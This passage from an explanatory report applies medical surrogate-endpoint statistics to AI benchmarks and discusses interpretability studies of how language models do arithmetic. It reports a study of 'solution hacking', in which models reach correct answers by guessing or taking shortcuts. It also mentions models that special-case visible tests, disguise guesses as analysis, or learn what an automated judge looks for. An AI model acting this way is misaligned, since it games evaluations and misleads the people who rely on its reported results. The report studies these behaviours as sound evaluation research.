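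Someone who had looked only at the intensive group would have concluded that lower HbA1c meant better survival, and would have recommended the strategy that killed more people. Whether patients with lower HbA1c survive better is a different question from whether a treatment that lowers HbA1c improves survival, and in this trial the answers were opposite. HbA1c is still useful as a surrogate for some outcomes, since lowering it protects the eyes and kidneys. DeMets warns more generally that an effect on a marker may go with one clinical outcome and not with others.

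### Benefits that a marker missed

Surrogates can also lead researchers to reject a treatment that works. In chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder, white blood cells cannot make enough superoxide, a chemical they use to kill bacteria and fungi. Patients therefore get repeated and sometimes fatal infections. Early laboratory work suggested that interferon gamma, an immune signalling protein, could raise superoxide production in some patients' cells, so superoxide was the natural marker for a short trial.

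In a study published in 1991, investigators instead counted serious infections in 128 patients for up to a year. Of the 63 patients on interferon gamma, 14 had at least one serious infection, compared with 30 of the 65 on placebo. The drug group had 20 serious infections in total, and the placebo group had 56. Yet they found no significant change in superoxide production. If the investigators had measured only superoxide, they would have rejected a drug that prevented most of these infections.

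The eye results from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial could have misled people in the same way. DeMets reports that early counts of microaneurysms, small bulges in the vessels of the retina, tended to favour ordinary treatment. Over a longer period, tight control of blood sugar clearly reduced visual impairment and the need for laser surgery. Errors like these are probably under-recorded, because if a company drops a drug that failed to move a marker, nobody runs the long trial that would expose the mistake.

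### How the inference breaks

Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials*, sorted the causes of failure with a set of causal diagrams. In the most favourable diagram the disease leads to the outcome only through the surrogate, and the treatment acts at that point:

$$\text{disease} \rightarrow \underset{\underset{\text{treatment}}{\uparrow}}{\text{surrogate}} \rightarrow \text{outcome}$$

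Everything the treatment does for the patient then shows up in the surrogate, which is roughly what the statistician Ross Prentice's 1989 criterion requires. Four other diagrams show how this can go wrong. Fleming and DeMets were writing about medicine, so the benchmark counterparts below are an extension proposed in this report.

**The marker lies off the causal path.** The disease produces both the marker and the outcome, so changing the marker leaves the outcome alone. Stained fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but scrubbing the fingers prevents nothing. HDL cholesterol seems to be a marker of this kind. *A benchmark fails this way when a model learns to use cues in the wording of the questions, which raises its score and leaves its reasoning as it was.*

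**The marker lies on only one of several paths.** The disease harms patients by several routes, and the treatment blocks only the route that runs through the marker. Patients may benefit, but by less than the marker suggests. Pelacarsen could be an example, since Lp(a) is one of many contributors to heart attacks, although the trial did not establish why the drug failed. *The benchmark version is a training method that improves a model's algebra, which the items test, and leaves its geometry as unsound as before, while the developer claims better mathematical reasoning.*

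**The treatment bypasses the marker.** Interferon gamma prevented infections by some route that did not show up in superoxide production. Maloney gives a cardiac example: beta blockers improved survival after heart attacks, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats. *Training could likewise replace shortcuts with sound reasoning on items that a model already answered correctly, and its score would not move.*

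**The treatment has separate harmful effects.** Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra beats and probably also made ischaemia deadlier. Torcetrapib caused harm that evacetrapib did not. *Training a coding model to pass tests might raise its score but also teach it to write special answers for the tests it can see, which would make its solutions to other problems less sound.* Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a harm of this kind outweighs the benefit.

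Fluoride fits this scheme less neatly. The usual objection to a surrogate is that the treatment also did something else, but fluoride did its harm in the same bone that raised the density reading. That harm could be classed as a separate effect, or density gained from fluoride could be considered a different marker from density in untreated bone. ACCORD can't be classified until someone explains the deaths in the trial.

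The diagrams are more useful for explaining why a marker failed or held than for predicting whether it will fail. A cardiologist in 1985 could have drawn the favourable diagram for extra heartbeats in good faith, and the available data would not have contradicted it. A randomised trial that counted deaths later exposed the error.

### Markers that earned trust

Researchers came to trust LDL cholesterol as a marker through trials of that kind. In a Scandinavian trial published in 1994, investigators gave 4,444 patients with coronary heart disease either simvastatin, a statin, or a placebo. Simvastatin lowered LDL cholesterol by 35%, and over about five years 182 patients taking it died, compared with 256 on placebo. By 2010 researchers had pooled 26 statin trials, with about 170,000 participants, and found that each reduction of 1 mmol/L in LDL cholesterol lowered the rate of major vascular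 events by about a fifth. Someone who knows how far a new statin lowers LDL can therefore predict roughly how many events it will prevent.

That prediction depends on how the drug lowers LDL. Torcetrapib cut LDL cholesterol by a quarter. Based on the statin trials, that should have prevented a good number of cardiovascular events, but patients taking it died more often. Several other types of LDL-lowering drug have succeeded, which reassured Ray about enlicitide. Their success makes LDL a more dependable marker for new drugs, though a fall in LDL still cannot rule out a harm specific to one drug.

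HIV research had two candidate markers, and they fared differently. The first was the CD4 count, the number of a type of immune cell that the virus destroys. It predicts which patients will become ill, but in three trials higher counts after treatment did not clearly mean less illness or death. DeMets describes the first, which compared two antiviral drugs, ddI and ddC, in 467 patients. After two months, CD4 counts were about 20 cells higher on ddI. But 157 patients on ddI and 152 on ddC went on to develop AIDS or die, and 100 patients died on ddI compared with 88 on ddC. Two later trials raised CD4 counts with the immune protein interleukin-2. Across some 5,800 patients, it produced no clear reduction in serious infections or deaths.

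The second marker, viral load, measures the amount of HIV in the blood. The causal case for it was stronger because the replicating virus drives the disease. Researchers pooled trials of antiviral drugs covering more than 5,000 patients and found that those whose viral load fell more in the first months were less likely to progress to AIDS or death. The pattern held across drug regimens and stages of infection. US regulators came to accept viral suppression as the main endpoint for new antiviral drugs. This evidence supports using viral load to measure whether such a drug controls HIV, but it provides little information about the drug's side effects, which trials have to record separately.

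A marker may work for one disease and not for a closely related one. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time before a tumour grows or the patient dies (progression-free survival) predicts overall survival well. It is a poor guide in breast cancer, where US regulators approved bevacizumab on the basis of progression-free survival and withdrew the approval after further trials found no effect on overall survival. Both examples come from *Proxy Praxis* (2025), a series on surrogate endpoints by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. *Proxy Praxis* also cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogate markers used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis linking treatment effects on the marker to effects on patients. Only three of the 37 had consistently strong support.

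Bone density misled doctors about fluoride but later became a trusted marker. From the mid-1990s, companies had to run large trials that counted fractures. Those trials also measured bone density, so they built up the evidence needed to judge the marker. A project called SABRE spent years collecting the data from companies and universities. In December 2025, the FDA (2025) accepted the percentage change in total hip bone density after 24 months as a validated surrogate in trials of postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture.

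*Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, by the SABRE researchers Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), analyses 22 placebo-controlled trials with 122,235 participants and compares each drug's effect on bone density with its effect on fractures. At 24 months, differences in the effect on density accounted for 73% of the variation between trials in the effect on vertebral fractures. The paper also estimates that, for all fractures that came to medical attention, a trial must show a density gain of about 2% before one can expect a significant reduction.

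None of the 22 trials tested fluoride. Fluoride raised density by 12% in the neck of the femur and 10% in a neighbouring part of the hip, so it would have easily met the SABRE threshold for predicting protection. The Institute for Progress calls fluoride a mechanistic exception because it altered the chemistry of bone directly, whereas nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that break bone down or build it. It adds that regulators now expect animal evidence linking density to bone strength before human trials begin, and that fluoride would not have passed. That seems a fair defence of the marker, but it relies on animal tests to catch the next exception, since a density scan would miss it as it did with fluoride.

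## Whether the score captures everything that matters

The density scan was misleading for fluoride because a gain in density after fluoride did not mean what the same gain meant after other osteoporosis drugs. A surrogate would avoid this kind of failure if a given reading meant the same thing whichever treatment produced it. Prentice (1989) formalized this condition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. It applies fairly directly to benchmarks, where the question is whether a correct answer means the same thing whichever model gave it.

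### Prentice's criterion

Let $T$ be the true endpoint, $S$ the surrogate and $Z$ the treatment a patient received. Prentice calls $S$ a surrogate for $T$ if a test of whether the treatment affects $S$ is also a valid test of whether it affects $T$. This definition concerns only whether there is an effect, not how large it is, and a surrogate that meets it does so only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure, for example, might stand in for coronary heart disease in a trial of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs.

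Checking the definition directly would take a large number of trials, as Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues point out in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies* (2014). Prentice therefore derived conditions that investigators can check within one trial. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, write them as follows, where $f(T \mid Z)$ is the distribution of $T$ among patients who received treatment $Z$:

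1. The treatment affects the true endpoint: $f(T \mid Z) \neq f(T)$.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate: $f(S \mid Z) \neq f(S)$.
3. The surrogate predicts the true endpoint: $f(T \mid S) \neq f(T)$.
4. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the true endpoint: $f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$.

The last condition is the demanding one, and statisticians usually call it Prentice's criterion. Its value shows up when one splits the effect on $T$ according to the level of $S$:

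$$f(T \mid Z) = \int f(T \mid S, Z)\, f(S \mid Z)\, dS = \int f(T \mid S)\, f(S \mid Z)\, dS$$

The first equality holds in any trial. The second requires the criterion, under which $Z$ appears only in $f(S \mid Z)$. The treatment can then affect $T$ only through $S$, so a treatment that has no effect on $S$ has no effect on $T$.

The reverse does not quite follow. Buyse and Molenberghs construct a data set in which the surrogate has three levels, and the outcome occurs in 20%, 50% and 80% of patients at those levels in both groups, so the criterion holds. Of 500 patients on the control treatment, 50, 300 and 150 are at the three levels, and of 500 on the new treatment, 150, 100 and 250. The treatment has a large effect on the surrogate, yet 280 patients in each group have the outcome, because the treatment moved patients out of the middle level in both directions and the effects on the outcome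 cancelled. This cannot happen when the surrogate has only two values, such as a right or wrong answer, and the four conditions are then equivalent to Prentice's definition.

Buyse and Molenberghs also discuss a real trial that compared interferon alfa with a placebo in patients with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys vision. The true endpoint was losing at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the candidate surrogate was losing at least two lines after six months. Interferon proved harmful. The table shows the patients who had lost three lines by the end of the year.

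| | Placebo | Interferon |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 39 of 103 (38%) | 47 of 87 (54%) |
| Had lost two lines at six months | 30 of 38 (79%) | 38 of 47 (81%) |
| Had not lost two lines at six months | 9 of 65 (14%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |

The treatment made a difference of 16 percentage points among all patients. If Prentice's criterion holds, patients with the same six-month reading should do equally well on either treatment, so the two columns should agree in each of the lower rows. They nearly agree for patients who had lost two lines, but differ by about 9 points for the others.

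### Why correlation is not enough

In that trial, the six-month reading predicted the later loss very well. Patients who had lost two lines at six months had about 19 times the odds of the later loss that other patients had. Even a surrogate this closely related to the outcome may not be safe to rely on.

*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that even a perfect correlation between the surrogate and the true endpoint would not be enough. Suppose the true endpoint is an exact multiple of the surrogate in each group of a trial, so each group's patients lie on a straight line. If the line is steeper in the treated group, the treatment can lower the average surrogate while raising the average true endpoint. For example, suppose higher values of both are worse, and the true endpoint is 0.5 times the surrogate on placebo and 0.8 times the surrogate on the drug. If the drug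 lowers the average surrogate from 50 to 40, it raises the average true endpoint from 25 to 32. Prentice's criterion rules this out because it requires both groups to share one line.

Something like this may happen with finasteride. In a large trial, the drug reduced the number of men who developed prostate cancer, but the cancers that did occur were more often high-grade, the kind more likely to kill. A count of cancers would then understate how dangerous each cancer was in the treated group, and whether the drug saves lives depends on whether the drop in the number of cancers outweighs the rise in their severity.

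The criterion is very hard to meet. Prentice considered using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for deaths in trials of mammography. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women outside it hardly ever die of the disease, whether or not they are screened. It also has to be narrow enough that women inside it face the same risk of death whether or not they are screened. Widening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the concept of a surrogate as he had defined it.

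### The proportion explained

It is also hard to show that a surrogate meets the criterion, as the interferon trial illustrates. The 9-point gap among patients who had not lost two lines is based on nine patients in each group, so it could easily be due to chance, and Buyse and Molenberghs treat the criterion as satisfied. But a standard 95% interval for the gap runs from about −7 to +24 points, so the same data are compatible with interferon having harmed many patients whose six-month reading looked fine.

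The criterion requires that no effect remain. A significance test can reveal a remaining effect, but when it finds none, the trial may have been too small. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, conclude that the conditions can expose a poor surrogate but can never validate a good one. Non-significant results can also make a good surrogate look poor, because many trials will show a significant effect on the surrogate but not on survival. In simulations of cancer screening trials, *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* found that trials detected an effect on the surrogate 76% of the time and an effect on deaths only 37% of the time.

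Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, tried to replace the yes-or-no test with an estimate. Let $\beta$ be the effect of the treatment on the true endpoint, and $\beta_S$ the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. The proportion of the treatment effect explained is

$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

If the surrogate captures the whole effect, no effect remains after adjusting for the surrogate, and $PE = 1$. Investigators could accept a surrogate if they were confident that $PE$ was at least some threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

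Freedman and colleagues tried this on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 men with high cholesterol. The drug's effect on heart attacks and coronary deaths was −0.261 on a logarithmic scale, and −0.131 after adjusting for each man's cholesterol level one year into the trial. Cholesterol therefore explained $1 - 0.131/0.261$, or about half, of the benefit. The 95% interval for this proportion ran from 0.07 to 5.91, which they describe as too wide to convey any useful information.

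The estimate is steadier when the treatment effect is large relative to its standard error. The cholestyramine effect was only about twice its standard error. Freedman and colleagues calculate that a useful estimate needs a ratio of about four, which prevention trials rarely produce. Even at that ratio, if a surrogate truly explained the whole effect, a trial would have only about a 25% chance of showing that it explained three quarters.

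The quantity also has faults that more patients would not fix. It isn't a true proportion, since it exceeds 1 whenever adjustment reverses the sign of the effect, and it is undefined when the total effect is zero. It depends on the scale. Freedman and colleagues give a case in which a surrogate explains 50% of an effect measured in log odds and 73% of the same effect measured in excess odds. It also assumes that the surrogate has the same relationship to the outcome in both groups, apart from a constant shift. If the slopes differ, as in the example of the two lines, there is no single adjusted effect to put in the formula, and Molenberghs and colleagues call the measure "problematic" in that case.

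Measurement error is also a problem. A man's cholesterol varies from one test to the next, so adjusting for a single reading leaves some of the drug's effect unaccounted for even if cholesterol explains all of it. Randomisation makes the two groups comparable overall, but patients with the same surrogate reading in different groups may still differ in other ways. For this reason, *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns that meeting the criterion does not establish a causal link.

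Manyara and colleagues now describe the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, thinks the criteria may have made people too pessimistic about surrogates, and many later studies instead measure how well effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome across many trials. The criteria can only reject a surrogate, not confirm one, but that is still useful for benchmarks, because many people accept the score as a surrogate without testing it.

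### What the criterion requires of a benchmark

The following translation, which is a proposal made here, again puts test items in the place of patients. Let $Z$ be the model. Put $S = 1$ if the model answers the item correctly, and $T = 1$ if it reaches the correct answer by sound steps. A wrong answer has $T = 0$ whichever model gave it, so only the correct answers matter, and the criterion becomes

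$$P(T = 1 \mid S = 1, Z = A) = P(T = 1 \mid S = 1, Z = B)$$

for any two models $A$ and $B$. The same share of correct answers must be sound in every model. If that share is $c$, each model's soundness is $c$ times its score. Two models with equal scores are then equally sound, and knowing which model is which gives no further information.

The share $c$ need not be 1 for a benchmark to rank models properly. If 30% of every model's correct answers were lucky guesses, the scores would overstate how often each one reasons soundly, but the order would still be right. The ranking becomes unreliable when $c$ varies between models. Suppose a model scores 60% and 90% of its correct answers are sound, while a retrained version scores 80% and only 60% of its correct answers are sound. The share of all questions answered soundly has fallen from 54% to 48%, although the score rose by 20 points.

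There is reason to expect the share to vary. Developers often train models by rewarding correct final answers, whether the model derived them or guessed. How often a model guesses may depend on details of its training that have little to do with how many problems it can solve.

### Solution hacking

Testing the criterion requires some judgment of soundness that does not come from the score. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, supply one for written solutions to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They define *solution hacking* as reaching the correct answer while replacing an essential step, the one the problem was meant to test, with a shortcut that experts would not accept as a legitimate method. Three questions decide whether a solution qualifies:

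- Does the shortcut replace an essential step, or only an incidental one?
- Does it bypass the ability the item tests, or is it merely a different way of using that ability?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer independently, or only show that the answer fits some of the conditions?

Testing a candidate answer can be acceptable in one solution and not in another. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It remembered thallium sulphate, confirmed that the figure matched, and stopped. It never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out. In a similar problem, a model first derived an equation linking the masses, then tried iron, checked every condition, and used the equation to exclude the alternatives. Ren and colleagues class the first solution as hacked and the second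 as clean, although both models tested a candidate.

To anchor these judgments, Ren and colleagues gave 300 solutions to experts with doctorates in the relevant field, who did not know which model had written them. One expert labelled each solution and later reviewed the label. The experts classed 35% of the solutions as hacked, but this is not an estimate of how common hacking is, because the researchers had deliberately included many suspicious solutions.

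They used the labels to build an automatic judge, which then assessed 3,528 solutions by eleven models. The judge is a panel of three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) that decides by majority vote. Each model receives the problem and the solution, but not the reference answer or whether the solution was correct. The panel agreed with the experts on 75% of the 300 solutions. It missed 39% of the hacked ones and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. One can correct a rate based on the panel's verdicts for these errors, but the correction depends on how common hacking is among the solutions under review.

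Hacking was much more common on hard problems. The judge flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to contest problems, and 37.4% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines. Part of the rise is because the two harder sets included solutions from weak older models and the easy set did not. For the strongest version from each family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

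These rates cover all solutions, right and wrong, so they do not show how much of a score comes from hacking. GPT-4.1, the weakest of the eleven, hacked 60% of its solutions, but only about 7% of those reached a correct answer. Difficulty alone does not explain the rates. PHYBench, a set of physics problems whose answers are often formulas, is among the hardest benchmarks in the study, but its rate was only 16%. Whole numbers and names of compounds are probably easier to guess and check than formulas.

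### Equal scores, unequal solutions

The relevant figure for Prentice's criterion is the share of *correct* answers that a model hacked. Ren and colleagues also report an adjusted score, which counts only correct answers that were not hacked. The table gives both figures for seven of the models.

| Model | Score | Share of correct answers hacked | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
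| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The score and the adjusted score correlate at 0.99 across these seven models. Part of this correlation is automatic, since a model cannot have more clean correct answers than correct answers, but the score does separate the strong models from the weak ones. Someone choosing between GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1 would make the same choice without considering how the models reached their answers.

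GPT-5.5's score is 1.2 points higher than Kimi-K3's, but its adjusted score is 3.7 points lower. The judge accepted 79% of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 89% of Kimi-K3's. The criterion requires these shares to be equal, so it is not met here. Even when we know an answer is correct, knowing which model gave it helps predict whether the solution was hacked.

The pair also shows that the proportion explained can take nonsensical values. Switching from GPT-5.5 to Kimi-K3 raises the adjusted score by 3.7 points. If the score had stayed at GPT-5.5's level and only the hacked share had changed, the adjusted score would have risen by about 4.8 points. The proportion of the difference explained by the score is therefore $1 - 4.8/3.7$, or roughly −30%.

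If the eleven models contributed about equally to the corpus, each wrote some 320 solutions, of which GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3 each got about 150 right. On that basis, the gap between 21% and 11% is larger than chance would usually produce, but Kimi-K3's 3.7-point lead in the adjusted score is not. The evidence that the two models' correct answers differ in quality is therefore stronger than the evidence that Kimi-K3 is the better model overall.

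Kimi-K3 also gave no response on 7.2% of items, and Ren and colleagues do not say how they scored these. If they excluded these items from the score, counting them as failures would lower Kimi-K3's adjusted score to about 38.7%, almost level with GPT-5.5. The share of its correct answers that were hacked would stay at 11%, although Kimi-K3 might well have guessed on some of the unanswered items if it had responded.

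The figures by subject give little support to another possible explanation, that the two models solved different problems and GPT-5.5 happened to solve those where shortcuts are easiest. Counting all solutions, GPT-5.5 had the higher hack rate in mathematics (26% against 12%), physics (11% against 5%) and chemistry (31% against 28%). The models may still have solved different mixes of problems within each subject.

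The judge's errors matter most if they favor one model over another. An earlier version of the judge tended to accept guesses surrounded by text that read like analysis. If Kimi-K3 presents its guesses more persuasively than GPT-5.5 does, some of the gap between their scores comes from a difference in writing.

Gemini 3.1 Pro does not belong in this comparison, although its hacked share of 8.2% was the lowest of all eleven models. It is on the judging panel with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, and no model may judge its own solutions. When a panel member wrote the solution, only the other two vote, and both must agree to flag it. That makes a flag less likely for these three models than for models outside the panel. The full panel judged both GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3.

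### Forbidding the shortcuts

Models differ in many ways, so comparing each model with itself under different prompts is closer to a clinical trial than comparing different models. Ren and colleagues gave the three panel models the same contest and frontier problems under a standard prompt and under four prompts that discouraged shortcuts. All four also allowed the model to reply that it could not solve the problem rigorously. The same voting rule applies under every prompt, so it does not distort this comparison.

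| Prompt | Score | Adjusted score | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0% |
| States how solutions will be graded | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Lists forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Demands proof that the answer is the only one | 37.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Requires a plan and labels for guessed steps | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

Under the strictest prompt, the score fell by 8.2 points and the adjusted score by 3.4, while the clean share of correct answers rose from 84% to 94%. If Prentice's criterion had held, the clean share would have stayed at 84% and the adjusted score would have fallen by about 7 points. Under the three milder prompts, the score fell by between 2 and 4 points while the adjusted score hardly changed. An evaluator who saw only the unadjusted scores would have concluded that all four prompts made the models worse at science.

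Ren and colleagues take the result as a sign that the models were never able to derive the lost answers. They argue that if the models had been able to, forbidding the shortcut should have produced more derivations and a higher adjusted score, which did not happen on the hardest problems. On contest mathematics, however, the adjusted score rose from 51.9% to 56.2% under one of the milder prompts, so some models that had taken a shortcut could evidently solve problems without it. A hacked solution therefore shows how the model answered on that occasion but is weaker evidence of what it can do.

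The strictest prompt also led models to decline problems they had previously solved properly. In physics, where few correct answers had come from shortcuts, this lowered the adjusted score from 26.7% to 20.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for most of the overall loss, with its adjusted score falling by 8.2 points, compared with 1.1 for GPT-5.2 and 0.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The prompts may also have taught the models what to hide. Ren and colleagues built the prompts and the judge from the same expert labels, so a model told to avoid guessing also learned roughly what the judge would look for. The option to decline was meant to make models less likely to disguise guesses, but if some still did, the adjusted scores under the stricter prompts are too high.

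### Unsound or merely unintended

The discussion above treats a hacked solution as unsound. But the definition of hacking combines two criticisms, that the solution avoids the ability the examiner wanted to test and that it fails to establish its answer. Only the second concerns soundness as the term is used here, since a model can choose its own method and still reason soundly.

An example that Ren and colleagues use to illustrate hacking shows the difference between the two complaints. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to produce it. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues object that this replaces the number theory with a local search, and verifies only that the candidate matches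 the given product.

But checking that the six primes multiply to the given number is enough to verify the answer, because every whole number has exactly one factorisation into primes. Provided the primality tests and the multiplication were correct, the model proved its answer. The method is sound, though it may not be what the examiner intended. It also works for other numbers of the same form, and a mathematician with a computer might well use it.

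Some solutions are unsound whatever the examiner had in mind. One model, asked to find the longest tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle, stated a formula as a known result, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted 1,038. The solution doesn't rule out a different formula that agrees on those three cases. In another solution, a model reported an exhaustive primality check on a number that is in fact $23^2 \times 1867$, which an expert caught by doing the arithmetic.

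A reasonable test for guess-and-check is whether the check would have exposed a wrong guess. Substituting a number into an equation may do this if the equation has only one solution. Comparing one remembered salt with one percentage doesn't expose a wrong guess unless the model also considers the other salts that might fit.

Recalled formulas are harder to classify. When asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope, one model abandoned its analysis, recalled that the answer was a parabola, and added two lines of justification. As with other remembered facts, this is a shortcut if the claim is that the model can derive results in mechanics, but not if the claim is only that it can answer engineers' questions. Similarly, Ren and colleagues advise against using their judge on subjects where recall is the intended method.

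Numerical search and enumeration, the two kinds of shortcut most likely to be conclusive, made up 16% of the flagged solutions in mathematics, 6% in chemistry and 2% in physics. Even if all of them were sound, about nine in ten flagged solutions would remain, most of them guessed answers or formulas. The judge was poor at telling one kind of shortcut from another, but the experts' labels also suggest that these two kinds are a small share of the flagged solutions. Of the 67 solutions that both the experts and an early version of the judge had flagged, the experts put only five in these two categories.

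The question remains open for GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3 because Ren and colleagues publish the breakdown by type for four other models but not these two. Conclusive searches would have to account for about half of GPT-5.5's hacked correct answers to close the gap with Kimi-K3, a much larger share than in the whole corpus. The gap therefore probably reflects more than a tendency to use unorthodox methods.

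### Solutions on the page

Ren and colleagues' labels describe written solutions, so their study tests how well the score indicates the quality of those solutions. A written solution may not match the model's internal computation. For instance, the model that "remembered" the parabola might have worked through some of the mechanics in its activations before it wrote anything.

The study therefore gives stronger evidence that Prentice's criterion fails for written reasoning than that it fails for internal computation. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3 may compute their answers equally soundly and differ only in what they write down, in which case the score could still be valid evidence of internal reasoning. The study does not rule this out, but it would be a strange defence of a benchmark, because we would be trusting reasoning that we have mostly not seen. We would need evidence about the computation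 itself to settle the question.

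## Right answers from unsound internal computation

Nobody appears to have traced how GPT-5.5 or Kimi-K3 solves a contest problem, so we cannot yet say whether their computations differ as much as their written solutions do. But researchers have traced how other language models add numbers, close brackets and name state capitals. They chose simple tasks partly because the work is slow. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to interpret what the tools reveal, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Some of the models reach right answers by methods that fail on other problems in the same range, while others work much as a careful person would.

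### Reading a network and altering it

Researchers can look inside a network by training a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to recover a fact, such as the answer to a sum, from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. To find out what affects the answer, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

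The usual intervention is activation patching. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used it on arithmetic problems roughly as follows:

1. Give the model "226 − 68 =" and record the probability it assigns to 158.
2. Give it a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and store the activations.
3. Run the first problem again, but replace the activation of one component with the stored one.
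4. Check whether 158 has become less probable and 38 more probable.

Let $r$ be the right answer to the first problem and $r'$ the right answer to the second. If $P$ is the model's probability for an answer before the replacement and $P^*$ its probability afterwards, the effect of the component is

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

The components with the largest effects form a candidate circuit. Researchers check it by replacing every activation outside it with that activation's average over many problems. If the model still answers well, the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, though other circuits may be too.

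### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Nikankin and colleagues investigated whether four language models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) do arithmetic by using an algorithm or by recalling memorised answers. In Llama3-8B they found a circuit that retained 96% of the model's performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer. A few attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position. Neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer there, and about 1.5% of the neurons in each layer are enough.

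Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a particular remainder. Several such rules apply to 226 − 68, and each adds a little support for 158. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind. When they disabled every neuron that followed a given rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covered fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%. The drop was not larger partly because other rules still supported the right answer. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or a memorised table.

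Rules of thumb can be sound if they cover every case, as the divisibility tricks do for primes below 500. A result between 150 and 159 that ends in 8 must be 158. But these neurons add support for candidates without strictly ruling any out, and some fail to respond to problems that fit their rule. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, but they gave slightly less total support to the right answer. If that explains the errors, they come from the same parts that produce the successes, and would count as a gap in the method rather than a slip under Millière and Rathkopf's test.

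Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B again, along with Llama3.1-8B, and found something more orderly. They gave the models every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. In the activations, each number $a$ has a position on a line and on four circles:

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

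The circle with $T = 10$ goes round once every ten numbers, so it records the last digit, and the circle with $T = 2$ records whether the number is even. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by rotating these circles, like adding hours by turning the hand of a clock. To test this in GPT-J, they replaced the activations for a number with a reconstruction built from the line and circles alone. The reconstruction raised the network's raw score for the right answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the original activations and 3.1 for a polynomial with equally many terms. For integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the reconstruction did worse than a generic statistical summary of the same size, so the models probably don't do arithmetic by rotation alone.

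The two accounts may describe the same computation. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 8 looks like a rule of thumb by itself, but it could also be responding to one position on the $T = 10$ circle. Whether the method works matters more for soundness than whether it should be called an algorithm. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% of these two-digit additions right, but GPT-J got only 80.5%, so GPT-J's method is not sound over that range.

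Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama-3 models use the same neurons when a calculation is written as bare symbols, as Python code and as a word problem. Scores varied widely by format. Of 2,520 multiplications, Llama-3-8B got 97% right as code, 75% as symbols and 65% as word problems. Yet many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats, and disabling them reduced performance in each.

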